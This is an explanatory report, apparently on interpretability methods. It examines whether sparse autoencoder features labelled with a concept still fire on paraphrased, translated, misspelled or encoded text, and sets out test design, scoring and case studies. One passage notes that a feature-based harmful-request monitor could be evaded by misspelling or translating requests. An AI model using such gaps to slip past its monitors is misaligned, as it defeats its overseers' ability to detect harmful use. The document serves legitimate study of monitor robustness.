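# Does a sparse autoencoder feature for a concept fire across paraphrase, translation, misspelling and obfuscated text?

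## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means for one to track a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Many features appear to stand for something a person could name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or harmful requests, and researchers label them accordingly. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may respond to harmful requests in general, or only to those in plain English with ordinary spelling. A list of texts the feature responded to usually looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test that keeps the content fixed and changes how it is written.

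### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Less common scripts break into smaller pieces. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single Arabic letter often takes up two tokens. For every token, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers with 768 entries in GPT-2 small and more in larger models. Each layer in turn adds its result to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "it" can contain a good deal of information about whatever "it" refers to. Most SAEs take the residual stream at one chosen layer as their input, one token at a time.

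A model's individual neurons are a poor guide to the concepts it represents. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap because there are too many for them all to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover these directions.

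### The autoencoder itself

The standard form has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

a = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

x' = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation at one token. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by x and adding the bias b_enc gives each feature a raw score, called its pre-activation. The rule s then sets most of these scores to zero, which leaves a, the list of feature activations. A feature fires at a token when its entry in a is above zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each feature that fired (its column of W_dec) by that feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant b_dec. The output x' should be close to x.

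Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x'‖² while keeping the number of active features small, through either a penalty on activity or a hard limit. It uses no list of concepts, and its objective doesn't reward a feature for covering every way of writing a concept. Separate features for the English and French versions would meet the objective just as well if they reconstructed the activations with as little error and as few active features.

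Two numbers describe the size of an SAE, its dictionary width (the number of features) and the number of features that fire at one token. Bricken and colleagues used widths from 512 to 131,072, and *DECODE* (2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical range. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. Far fewer features fire at any one token. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examined an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which about 107 out of a million features are active on average. Because features are usually inactive, it is easy to overlook one that unexpectedly fails to fire.

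### Three rules that decide whether a feature fires

The rule s comes in three main versions, and a feature can drop out under each of them for a different reason.

ReLU, the oldest, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a feature is inactive only when its pre-activation is zero or lower. Bricken and colleagues combined it with an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of all activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that a typical feature's pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU therefore produces some weak false activations. Lowering the bias removes them, but also makes the SAE underestimate the genuine activations.

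Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives every feature its own learned threshold. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. This removes the false alarms, but a feature can also output zero on a rewritten text when its pre-activation is still well above zero.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, has no threshold. It keeps the k largest scores at each token, where k is the active budget, and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore turn off even when its own score is unchanged, because other features' scores have risen above it. This matters in experiments with paraphrases. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that once the budget is full, any newly active feature forces another one off. Gao and colleagues thought a fixed number per token was probably not the best choice. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*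 (2024) relaxes this limit by applying the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that some get more features than others. After training, users commonly replace this selection with a fixed cutoff estimated from the training data, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. In a test, such an SAE then behaves like one with thresholds.

Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 3.0 on a sentence and 1.0 on the same sentence with spelling mistakes. The feature fires on both versions under ReLU, but only on the clean one under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5. Under TopK with k = 64, it fires on the misspelled version only if fewer than 64 other features score above 1.0 at that token, and the odd fragments produced by a misspelling may well activate other features. Recording only whether the feature fired hides these differences, so the pre-activations are worth recording too.

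### Where labels come from

An SAE has hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In the usual procedure, as Tian and colleagues describe it, researchers collect texts on which a feature is active, ask a language model to describe what the texts share, and then check whether a second language model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The research group EleutherAI released an open-source version in July 2024 that marks the words on which the feature is active in each excerpt. In one example, "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are marked, so a reader or a language model can guess that the feature has to do with idioms. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features this way at about $1,300.

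Labels made like this can be too broad, too narrow or simply wrong. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that is active on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it scores well because the score depends mostly on whether the label covers the cases where the feature fires, and drops little if it also covers others. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a simpler example. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contain "Tom" only after "Hello", the label will be "Tom" and its score will be perfect. Labels can also be too narrow. EleutherAI found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples missed the feature's weaker activity, and that sampling across the whole range worked better. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature's published label was simply wrong: it described web development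 instructions, but the feature tracked the programming language Dart.

More careful labelling would fix some of this, but it can't show which instances of the concept the feature misses, because the list includes only texts on which the feature fired. Tian and colleagues note that even if all the activating examples of the harmful-request feature are harmful requests, they don't show how many harmful requests the feature misses. Shi and colleagues describe a known mechanism, absorption, by which a feature can fail to fire on part of its concept while its top examples remain just as precise.

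The scarcity of some scripts in the text collection adds to the problem. In the training data that Bricken and colleagues used, Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of tokens. Tian and colleagues searched two million tokens for examples, and at that rate a sample of that size would contain about 2,600 Arabic tokens across all subjects. The top examples for a moderately rare concept's feature would look the same whether the feature responded perfectly to the concept in Arabic or not at all.

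People are also quick to find patterns. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for a common theme in sets of top-activating sentences. They found one in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The experiment was small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions) and predates SAEs for language models, but it is a good reason not to treat a convincing list of examples as strong evidence.

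### The concept, the model's representation and the feature

A concept, the language model's representation of it, and the SAE feature for it are easily confused. The concept is what people understand, and it is the same whether the text has "dog", "perro" or "d0g". The representation is whatever carries that concept inside the model. It may be a single direction, several directions for different languages, or nothing at all if an odd spelling has broken the word into fragments that the model does not connect with dogs. The feature is one SAE's learned estimate of a direction, and its label is a language model's guess about what that estimate represents.

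Papers use the word "feature" differently. Bolik and colleagues reserve it for a concept the model itself operates on and call the SAE's unit a "latent". Shi and colleagues also prefer "latent", because researchers hope to establish that the unit matches the model's own features and the name shouldn't assume it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the SAE's numerical value a feature and the human description a concept, and use "interpretable feature" when the value tracks whether a single concept is present. From here on, "feature" means the SAE's unit, whether or not it matches anything in the model.

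A high automated labelling score is probably weak evidence that a feature tracks the concept in its label. Shi and colleagues report a control in which Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the SAE at its random starting values, or kept the learned directions close to their starting values, and trained the rest as usual. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. I don't think this shows that SAEs learn nothing, since the unfrozen parts were still trained and some other tests do distinguish the two kinds.

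A high label score is thus weak evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. Similarly, when a feature labelled "dogs" does not fire on "d0g", the model may not have recognised the word, the SAE may have missed what the model recognised, or the label may have been wrong.

### Sensitivity, specificity and context-independence

Two rates describe how well a feature tracks a concept. Sensitivity is the share of concept-containing texts on which the feature fires, and specificity is the share of all other texts on which it does not fire.

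Suppose a feature labelled "dogs" fires whenever an English text uses the word "dog" for the animal, and never otherwise. It doesn't fire on texts about cats, the weather or hot dogs, so its specificity is 100%. If 60 of 100 texts about dogs use that word and the other 40 use "puppy", "perro", "Hund" or "d0g" instead, the feature fires on 60 of them, so its sensitivity is 60%. Someone who tested it only on English sentences with the word "dog" would measure 100% for both and conclude that it tracks dogs.

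A feature's sensitivity always depends on the set of texts used to measure it. Context-independence is a stronger property, which requires the feature to fire wherever its concept is present, regardless of the surrounding text or the surface form (the language, script, wording and spelling). Sensitivity has to stay high in each form separately, since a high average over mostly English texts can hide a complete failure in Swahili. Specificity also has to stay high, because a feature that fires on everything would pass any test of sensitivity.

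Other authors use these words differently. For Bricken and colleagues, high specificity means that the concept is usually present when the feature is on, which statisticians call precision. Their Arabic-script feature shows how much the two measures can differ. Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens it fires on, so its precision is 81%. But Arabic is so rare in the data that the feature can fire on at most about 3 in 10,000 non-Arabic tokens, so its specificity in the sense used here is above 99.9%. Almost any feature for a rare concept will have high specificity on random text, so a useful test needs negative controls, which are texts that lack the concept but match the test texts in length, language or letters.

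EleutherAI calls a feature context-independent if it fires on a particular token among randomly chosen ones. The "dogs" feature might pass that test if it were triggered only by the token "dog", but it would not fire on "perro".

### What people use labelled features for

How much a missed translation or misspelling matters depends on how the feature is used. Some researchers study features to learn how a model arrives at its answers. Misses narrow what they can conclude, because studying a harmful-request feature with poor sensitivity mainly reveals something about the particular inputs that activate it, as Tian and colleagues observe. Others use features for auditing. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* builds them into detectors of machine-written text, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses them to interpret AI agents' tool use, treating its feature labels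 as brief anchors for the reader rather than definitive names. Features are also used for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature to change what the model writes. The best-known case is an Anthropic chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses.

Of these uses, monitoring is the most vulnerable to a feature that misses some forms of its concept. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring among their aims in 2023, but a monitor that fires on harmful requests only in well-spelled English will miss requests that someone has misspelled or translated to evade it. There is reason to doubt SAEs in this role even on ordinary text. Peng and colleagues review a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues over 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues conclude that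 SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, and may be less effective for acting on known concepts. A feature that covers half its concept can still be useful for discovery, as long as nobody treats its firing rate as a count of how often the concept occurs.

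## How to build the test: word lists, controls and scores

Forty sentences that mention a concept, each rewritten in several ways, are enough to show whether a feature usually still fires after a given kind of rewriting. The hard part is choosing the sentences so that when the feature fails to fire, there is one likely explanation. The example throughout is an invented feature labeled "earthquake".

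### Settling the rules in advance

Before looking at any activations, the tester writes down what counts as the concept. For "earthquake", this might be any mention of a sudden shaking of the ground caused by movement in the Earth's crust. The tester also decides whether to count borderline cases, such as "a political earthquake", "earthquake insurance", and a sentence that gives a Richter magnitude without using the word "earthquake". If these decisions wait until the results are in, the tester can too easily conclude that the sentences the feature missed were not about earthquakes.

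*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features fire on the same sentence in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne then read 60 of the misses. The concept in the feature's label was at least partly present in 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. Where the concept was absent, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason, so the miss on the Serbian version was not a failure to detect it. The figures are rough because Karne was the only rater and knew which script each miss came from.

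Researchers also need to choose the layer, the tokens to read, the cutoff for firing and a way to settle disagreements between raters in advance. When two raters corrected the same paraphrase differently, Karne chose between the corrections by whether the sentence's index number was odd or even, a rule set before looking at any corrections.

Splitting the sentences into a practice set and a held-out set also helps, provided all versions of a sentence stay in the same set. The tester can pick the feature, repair clumsy wording and choose a cutoff on the practice set, then score the held-out set once. This matters most when the tester chose the feature because it did well. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, each of which fires at random on half of all texts. Given five earthquake texts and five others, about 16 features would fire on all five earthquake texts and none of the others by chance.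 Real features fire much less often, but a search through thousands of them still turns up some that match by chance.

### Matched sentences

Each test sentence starts as a carrier, a sentence with a gap for the concept word, such as "The school stayed closed for a week after the ___." Filling the gap in different ways gives versions that differ in one respect.

| Condition | What goes in the gap | Expected result |
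|---|---|---|
| Clean English | earthquake | fires |
| Synonym | tremor | fires |
| Translation (whole sentence) | terremoto | fires |
| Script (whole sentence in Russian) | землетрясение, then zemletryasenie | fires on both |
| Misspelling | earhtquake | fires |
| Jumbled but readable | eathrqauke | fires |
| Encoding (Base64) | ZWFydGhxdWFrZQ== | fires, if the model can decode it |
| Same letters, unreadable | uqkreahtae | silent |
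| Different event | flood | silent |

This carrier sentence provides few clues to the missing word, since a school might close for a week after a flood, a fire or a strike. If the feature fires, the word in the gap is therefore the likely cause. "The ___ measured 7.1 on the Richter scale" would be a poor carrier because the rest of the sentence supplies the concept. Attention uses only earlier tokens, so "Richter" cannot affect the activation at the gap before it, but it can make the feature fire later in the sentence.

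"Quake" would test very little as a synonym for "earthquake" because it is part of that word, while "tremor" can also mean a shaking hand. The translation has to cover the whole sentence, because "after the terremoto" introduces a second change by mixing two languages. Comparing English with Russian changes both the language and the script, so a separate test of script needs the same Russian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters. Serbian suits this test better because people write it in both scripts every day.

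*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates misspellings by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or getting the capitals wrong. It leaves numbers alone because nobody can recover a mistyped number. It alters a random share of all the words in a text, which suits a test of the whole model better than a test of one feature, where the typo belongs in the concept word. If the share is 20%, about four in five sentences keep "earthquake" intact, and the result mostly shows how typos in nearby words affect the feature.

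Language models can write the versions quickly, but someone has to check them. Karne had Claude paraphrase the English sentences and translate the paraphrases, then regenerated any that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity. Native speakers reviewed the results and accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones. Without such a check, a tester could mistake a bad translation for a failure of the feature, and bad translations are most common in the languages where testers already expect failures.

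The feature must also fire on ordinary short texts. Tian and colleagues found that many features stop firing when their activating examples are cut to about 20 tokens, so they kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened texts. A tester can apply the same filter before writing any sentences.

### Scrambled strings as test cases and as controls

A scrambled word can be a test case or a negative control, depending on whether a reader can still work out the original. For "earthquake", the feature should fire on "eathrqauke", which keeps the first and last letters and most of the order, but not on "uqkreahtae", which has the same ten letters in an order that hardly anyone would recognize.

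A feature that fires on "eathrqauke" but not on "uqkreahtae" behaves as a concept feature should. A feature that fires on both may be responding to strange strings of letters or to the surrounding text. If it fires on neither, the tester can't yet tell whether the feature missed the concept or the model failed to recognize the word.

A control string with the same letters as a real word will still have different tokens, since a tokenizer will split the two in different places. To control for this, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, made nonwords by shuffling tokens between real words while keeping each token in its usual position, so that the "ing" from "directing" still came at the end. A simple classifier that used the last token's vector in Llama 2 7B told words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy. The model's activations thus differ between a real word and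 a plausible string of word parts, and a feature for a real concept should reflect that difference.

Some models can solve anagrams, especially when the carrier narrows down the possibilities, so a capable model may be able to read a string that was meant to be unreadable. The tester should check these strings for recognition too, and drop any that the model decodes.

### Unrelated sentences as controls and as new surroundings

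Unaltered sentences about other subjects show how often the feature fires without the concept. Karne paired each test sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script, within three words of its length, so that a feature couldn't pass just by responding to long sentences or to Cyrillic.

Random sentences are an easy control, and EleutherAI warns that they give only a weak signal about whether a label is too broad. A feature for natural disasters would not fire on sentences about museums or tax law, so it would pass as an earthquake feature. The list needs near misses such as floods, landslides and underground explosions, preferably in the same carrier sentences. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. A language model receives 30 tokens from inside a set and 30 from outside it, and has to state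 a rule that separates them. The outside tokens match the inside ones in length, in frequency and in whether they are English words, so none of these traits alone can produce a good rule. The rule is then scored on held-out tokens.

The tester can also put the concept word in an unrelated sentence, for example by adding "after the talk on the earthquake" to "The library's new opening hours start on Monday." If the feature fires only on the longer sentence, the added words are responsible, and the feature does not need a news report around the word. EleutherAI's test of context-independence goes further and puts 19 random tokens around the one that activates the feature. A feature tied to a single token can pass that test, so the tester should also place "terremoto" and the misspelled forms in new surroundings.

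### Checking that the model recognised the word

If the feature fails to fire on "earhtquake", the miss counts against it only if the language model recognised the word. The simplest check is to ask the same model to define or translate the altered word, without including the correct spelling in the prompt. The tester can then count misses on words the model defined or translated correctly separately from the other misses.

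A correct definition is good evidence, but not proof, that the model represents the word at the layer the SAE reads. The model may identify the word only in later layers, or only when asked to define it. Two studies describe ways to look for the word inside the model instead.

Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of a split word and looked for the closest match among the model's input vectors for whole words. In Llama 2 7B, the closest match was the right word more than 80% of the time at the best layer when they split ordinary words without changing the spelling, and about 40% of the time when typos caused the split. Many of a feature's misses on misspelled words may therefore occur because the model failed to recover the word. The best layer was around the fifteenth, and accuracy was high only from about the eighth, so a feature from layer 3 could miss a split word that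 the model puts together a few layers later.

One study tested words that are split into pieces because they are too long or rare to have their own vector. It inserted the vector of each word's last piece into the prompt "Repeat this word twice" and checked whether the model wrote the word. The model did so for 64% of the words at the best layers. For about 23%, it never wrote the word, whichever layer the vector came from, even though the spelling was correct. A failure on this test therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the word.

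*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a recovery score for models given text one character at a time. At each position in a layer, the method lists the five vocabulary tokens that best match the model's vector. The score is the share of the text's original tokens that appear on any of those lists. It is a useful measure, but it doesn't rank models by how much accuracy they keep on such text. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56% to 71% of the tokens, more than Qwen2.5 7B's 51% to 55%, yet it lost 31 to 36 percentage points of accuracy on four question sets while Qwen lost only 2 to 9. A tester would do well to ask the model for a definition as well as inspect its internal vectors, and to be suspicious when the two checks disagree.

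### Which tokens to read

The tester should record the feature's activation at every token. "Earthquake" may be one token and "earhtquake" three or four, and a model tends to combine the pieces of a split word at the last one. The accuracy of Kaplan and colleagues' word classifier fell from 89% to 61% when they applied it one token earlier. A tester who checked only the first piece of "earhtquake" could easily record a miss when the feature had fired on a later piece.

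These activations then have to be reduced to one result per sentence. One option is to use only the last token, usually the full stop. Karne did this in the label study and in a smaller one, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026). In the label study, Karne compared this method with two alternatives and found that only the last token cleanly separated matching sentences from unrelated ones. Averaging over tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer, and taking each feature's highest activation pushed the overlap between sentences close to its maximum. Those comparisons used the whole set of active features. A single feature may fire on the word "earthquake" but no longer be active at the full stop, which can be many tokens later.

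Counting a hit if the feature fires on any token avoids that problem, but gives longer texts more chances of a false alarm. In Karne's data, the same sentence takes about 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire in 2.6% of the English sentences and 4.4% of the Serbian ones. The marker that many models place at the start of a text can also distort this score. *A Single Neuron for 'And' in Six Languages*, a personal project page, reports 5,015 features that seemed to fire on every token. They were responding to the opening marker, but a bug had hidden this.

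Averaging has the opposite fault of lowering the score for longer texts. An activation of 6.0 on one token averages 0.23 over 26 tokens of English and 0.13 over 45 tokens of Serbian, so with a cutoff of 0.2 the English would count as a hit and the Serbian as a miss.

For one feature, a sensible compromise is to count a hit if it fires on any piece of the concept word or on the token or two after it, and to also report the whole-sentence result. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns and found that, in the early layers of some models, features missing at the noun were detected considerably more often when they searched the whole phrase.

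### How strong an activation has to be

Most studies count a feature as firing if its activation is above zero, which is a stricter rule for some SAEs than for others. It is fairly strict for JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Karne checked one layer of Gemma 3 27B and found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, with 11.6% of active features within 10% of theirs. The smallest threshold in that layer was about 201. *One Language, Two Scripts* used a cutoff of 0.1 with SAEs from the same collection, which probably gave the same results as a cutoff of zero.

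Under TopK, the feature's rank is worth recording because an activation of zero doesn't show how close the feature came to firing. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists features that ranked 128th on a sentence, the last place in the budget, and fell outside it after a paraphrase. One dropped to 134th on a sentence about ad blockers, and another to 223rd on a sentence about Barack Obama. Both have an activation of zero on the paraphrase, though the first missed the budget by only six places.

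Raising the cutoff above zero reduces false alarms but increases misses. EleutherAI found that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to its main concept than its strong ones, so a higher cutoff should remove more mistakes than real detections in clean text. But a misspelling or translation may weaken real detections too. The tester can choose a higher cutoff on the practice set and report results at both zero and that cutoff.

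*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scores a feature by the probability that it is more active on a text with the concept than on one without it. This score needs no cutoff. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the earthquake feature's activation drops from 6.0 on clean sentences to 1.0 on misspelled ones, and stays at zero on text that isn't about earthquakes. The feature still scores 1 on the misspelled sentences because it distinguishes them from the other text, but a monitor with its alarm set at 2.0 would miss all of them.

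It also helps to record how well the SAE's reconstruction x' matches the model's activation x at each token. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures this as 1 − ‖x' − x‖/‖x‖ and points out that no analysis of features can detect what the reconstruction leaves out. If this figure drops sharply on misspelled text, the word may still be present in the model's activations but missing from all of the SAE's features.

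### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and overlap

For one feature, two rates do most of the work:

miss rate = (pairs where the feature fires on the original but not on the rewrite) / (pairs where it fires on the original)

false-alarm rate = (negative controls on which the feature fires) / (all negative controls)

The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The miss rate leaves out sentences on which the feature didn't fire before rewriting, because rewriting didn't cause those failures. The remaining sentences include some on which the feature barely fired. Almost any change will switch it off there, so even a harmless rewrite produces some misses. The tester needs to know this baseline rate. Karne used English paraphrases and the original Russian sentences as the baseline and compared the Serbian results with it.

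The false-alarm rate, which is how often a feature fires on unrelated sentences, gives a lower reference level for the scores. In the earliest layer, Karne's features fired on 22% or 23% of unrelated sentences, depending on the language, so some of their apparent successes on translations probably came from features that fire on a lot of text anyway. In the deepest layer, they fired on only 4% to 6%.

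Many studies instead compare all the features that fire on two texts, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of active features. The index runs from 0, when they share no features, to 1, when they are identical. It summarizes well how much a rewrite changes the SAE's output as a whole, but it can be badly misleading about a single feature.

Suppose 20 features fire on the clean sentence, about as many as in Karne's SAEs, and one of them is the earthquake feature. On the misspelled version, the other 19 fire again, along with a new feature for typos. The overlap is 19/21, or 0.90, but the monitor fails because the earthquake feature doesn't fire. Now suppose that on a Spanish translation only ten of the original features fire, along with ten new ones. The earthquake feature may still be among those ten, even though the overlap is only 10/30, or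 0.33.

An overlap score is also hard to interpret without the score for unrelated sentences. In Karne's smaller study, unrelated sentences in the two Serbian scripts had an average overlap of 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences had 0.19. These overlaps are too high to be due to chance, because two random sets of 50 features from that SAE's 65,536 would share 0.04 of a feature on average. The shared features probably respond to things like the language or the full stop.

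### A worked example with invented numbers

The test for the earthquake feature uses 40 clean English sentences, misspelled versions of the same 40, and 40 unrelated sentences. The feature fires on 38 of the clean sentences, on the misspelled versions of 21 of those 38, and on one unrelated sentence.

| | Fires on misspelled version | Silent on misspelled version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on clean version | 21 | 17 | 38 |
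| Silent on clean version | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The feature's sensitivity is 38/40, or 95%, on clean text and 21/40, or 52.5%, on misspelled text. The miss rate is 17/38, about 45%. It excludes the two sentences in the bottom row because the feature didn't fire on them even when they were spelled correctly.

Forty sentences leave a fair amount of uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate behind an observed proportion p in a sample of n:

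(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.525 and n = 40, the Wilson interval is 0.523 ± 0.148, so the feature's true sensitivity to misspelled text could plausibly be from about 37% to 67%. The simpler textbook formula works almost as well here but is unreliable near 0 and 1. For the one false alarm in 40, it gives a range that starts below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 13%.

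We can be much more certain that misspelling has an effect than of how large the effect is. In 17 pairs the feature fired only on the clean version, and in no pair did it fire only on the misspelled version. If misspelling made no difference, each of these 17 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this lopsided would occur about once in 65,000 tries.

Suppose the tester now asks the model to define each of the 38 misspelled words, and it gets 30 right, including all 21 on which the feature fired. Of the 17 words the feature missed, the model couldn't define eight. It defined the other nine correctly, so its trouble with spelling doesn't explain those misses. The feature's miss rate on words the model can define is therefore 9 out of 30, or 30%.

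A false-alarm rate of 1 in 40 is too high when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sentences mention an earthquake, all with correct spelling. At 95% sensitivity, the feature fires on 95 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it also fires on about 2,500 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 4% of its firings are on sentences about earthquakes. If all 100 sentences had misspellings, the share would be about 2%. For even half of the firings to be correct when the spelling is correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 1 in 1,000. Forty unrelated sentences are too few to establish a rate that low; it would take roughly 3,000 without a single false alarm.

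## Case studies of single features

The first evidence on whether features follow concepts or ways of writing came from close study of single features. Bricken and colleagues published detailed cases from their one-layer model in 2023. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ran similar tests on an open model, where some features passed and many didn't.

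### Arabic script

The Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' study is unusually easy to check, because a computer can recognize Arabic script without help. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own. This let the researchers compute a score for any string s:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is above zero when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. It was used instead of human judgment on 40 million tokens.

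The feature is much more precise when it fires strongly. Only 25% of the tokens on which it was barely active were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. The evidence for sensitivity is a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the computed score. This is high, but the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature fired can't be calculated from it, because a correlation combines misses with false alarms and also depends on activation strength.

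In a random sample of text, the main Arabic-script feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and each time another Arabic-script feature fired instead. When a letter takes up two tokens, the main feature usually fires only on the second, while a different one fires on the first. A tester would therefore record many misses when scoring each token separately, but probably very few when scoring whole sentences.

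The same method gave correlations of 0.8 for a DNA sequence feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew script feature and 0.38 for a feature for Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. Some of the disagreement between the computed score and the features came from errors in the score. It didn't count DNA sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", as DNA, but the feature correctly fired on them. It also counted hexadecimal strings as Base64, although the SAE had a separate feature for those.

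The Arabic feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script, so in this report's terms it tracks a surface form rather than a concept. If its label is right, it should fire on an Urdu sentence about tax but not on an Arabic sentence written in Latin letters. A "dogs" feature, by contrast, should still fire on a sentence about dogs after transliteration.

### Base64, in three dictionary sizes

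A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, as happened with Base64. In Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of a Base64 string. With 4,096 features, three Base64 features together covered about the same tokens, and with 16,384 there were many more.

Of the three features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature exists because of how the tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so after a single-digit token, the next token can't start with a digit. Knowing this helps the model predict the next token.

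The third feature, which was harder to interpret, appears to fire on Base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than, say, an image. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is Base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that most activated each of the three features and found stretches of readable characters only in the examples for this one.

This apparent response to content doesn't require the model to decode anything. In the standard character code for English text, every byte begins with a zero, so the first of every four Base64 characters can only be a capital letter or one of a to f. A one-layer model could easily learn patterns like this. Even if the model does decode the string, the feature marks only that it encodes text, whatever the text is about. An encoded sentence about earthquakes and an encoded recipe would presumably both activate it.

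Whether a test records a miss also depends on the width of the dictionary. With the same model and the same string, someone testing "the Base64 feature" on a digit would record a hit in a 512-feature dictionary, but a miss in a 4,096-feature dictionary if they had picked the letter feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is a much better candidate for a concept. It comes from an SAE trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE has about 34 million features, of which about 12 million fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

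To measure precision, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 cases in which the feature fired, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the bridge was irrelevant to the whole text, a 1 that the text was only vaguely related, a 2 that the link to the highlighted words was loose, and a 3 that the feature cleanly identified those words. Nearly all the strong activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Like any list of activating texts, the grades don't measure how often the feature fails to fire on text about the bridge.

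Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a "basic check", they took the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the SAE.

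This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English spelling. The Russian text translates the bridge's name and the Greek text writes it in Greek letters, so neither contains "Golden Gate" in its English spelling. It is weaker evidence about which part of those sentences activates the feature, because an encyclopedia's opening line contains many clues, and both texts also mention San Francisco and a suspension bridge. A plainer sentence, such as the Russian for "We took a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge", would test the name by itself, and the opening line of an article on another suspension bridge would be a good control.

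The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is probably the study's most striking result, since a photograph shares no wording with a sentence. Some features fire on almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded most strongly.

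On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features include two that are tied to wording: one for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", and one for the word "bridge" in several languages. Someone searching with that English phrase could have picked either one instead of the feature for the landmark, and a hasty label might not distinguish the three.

### Code errors and typos

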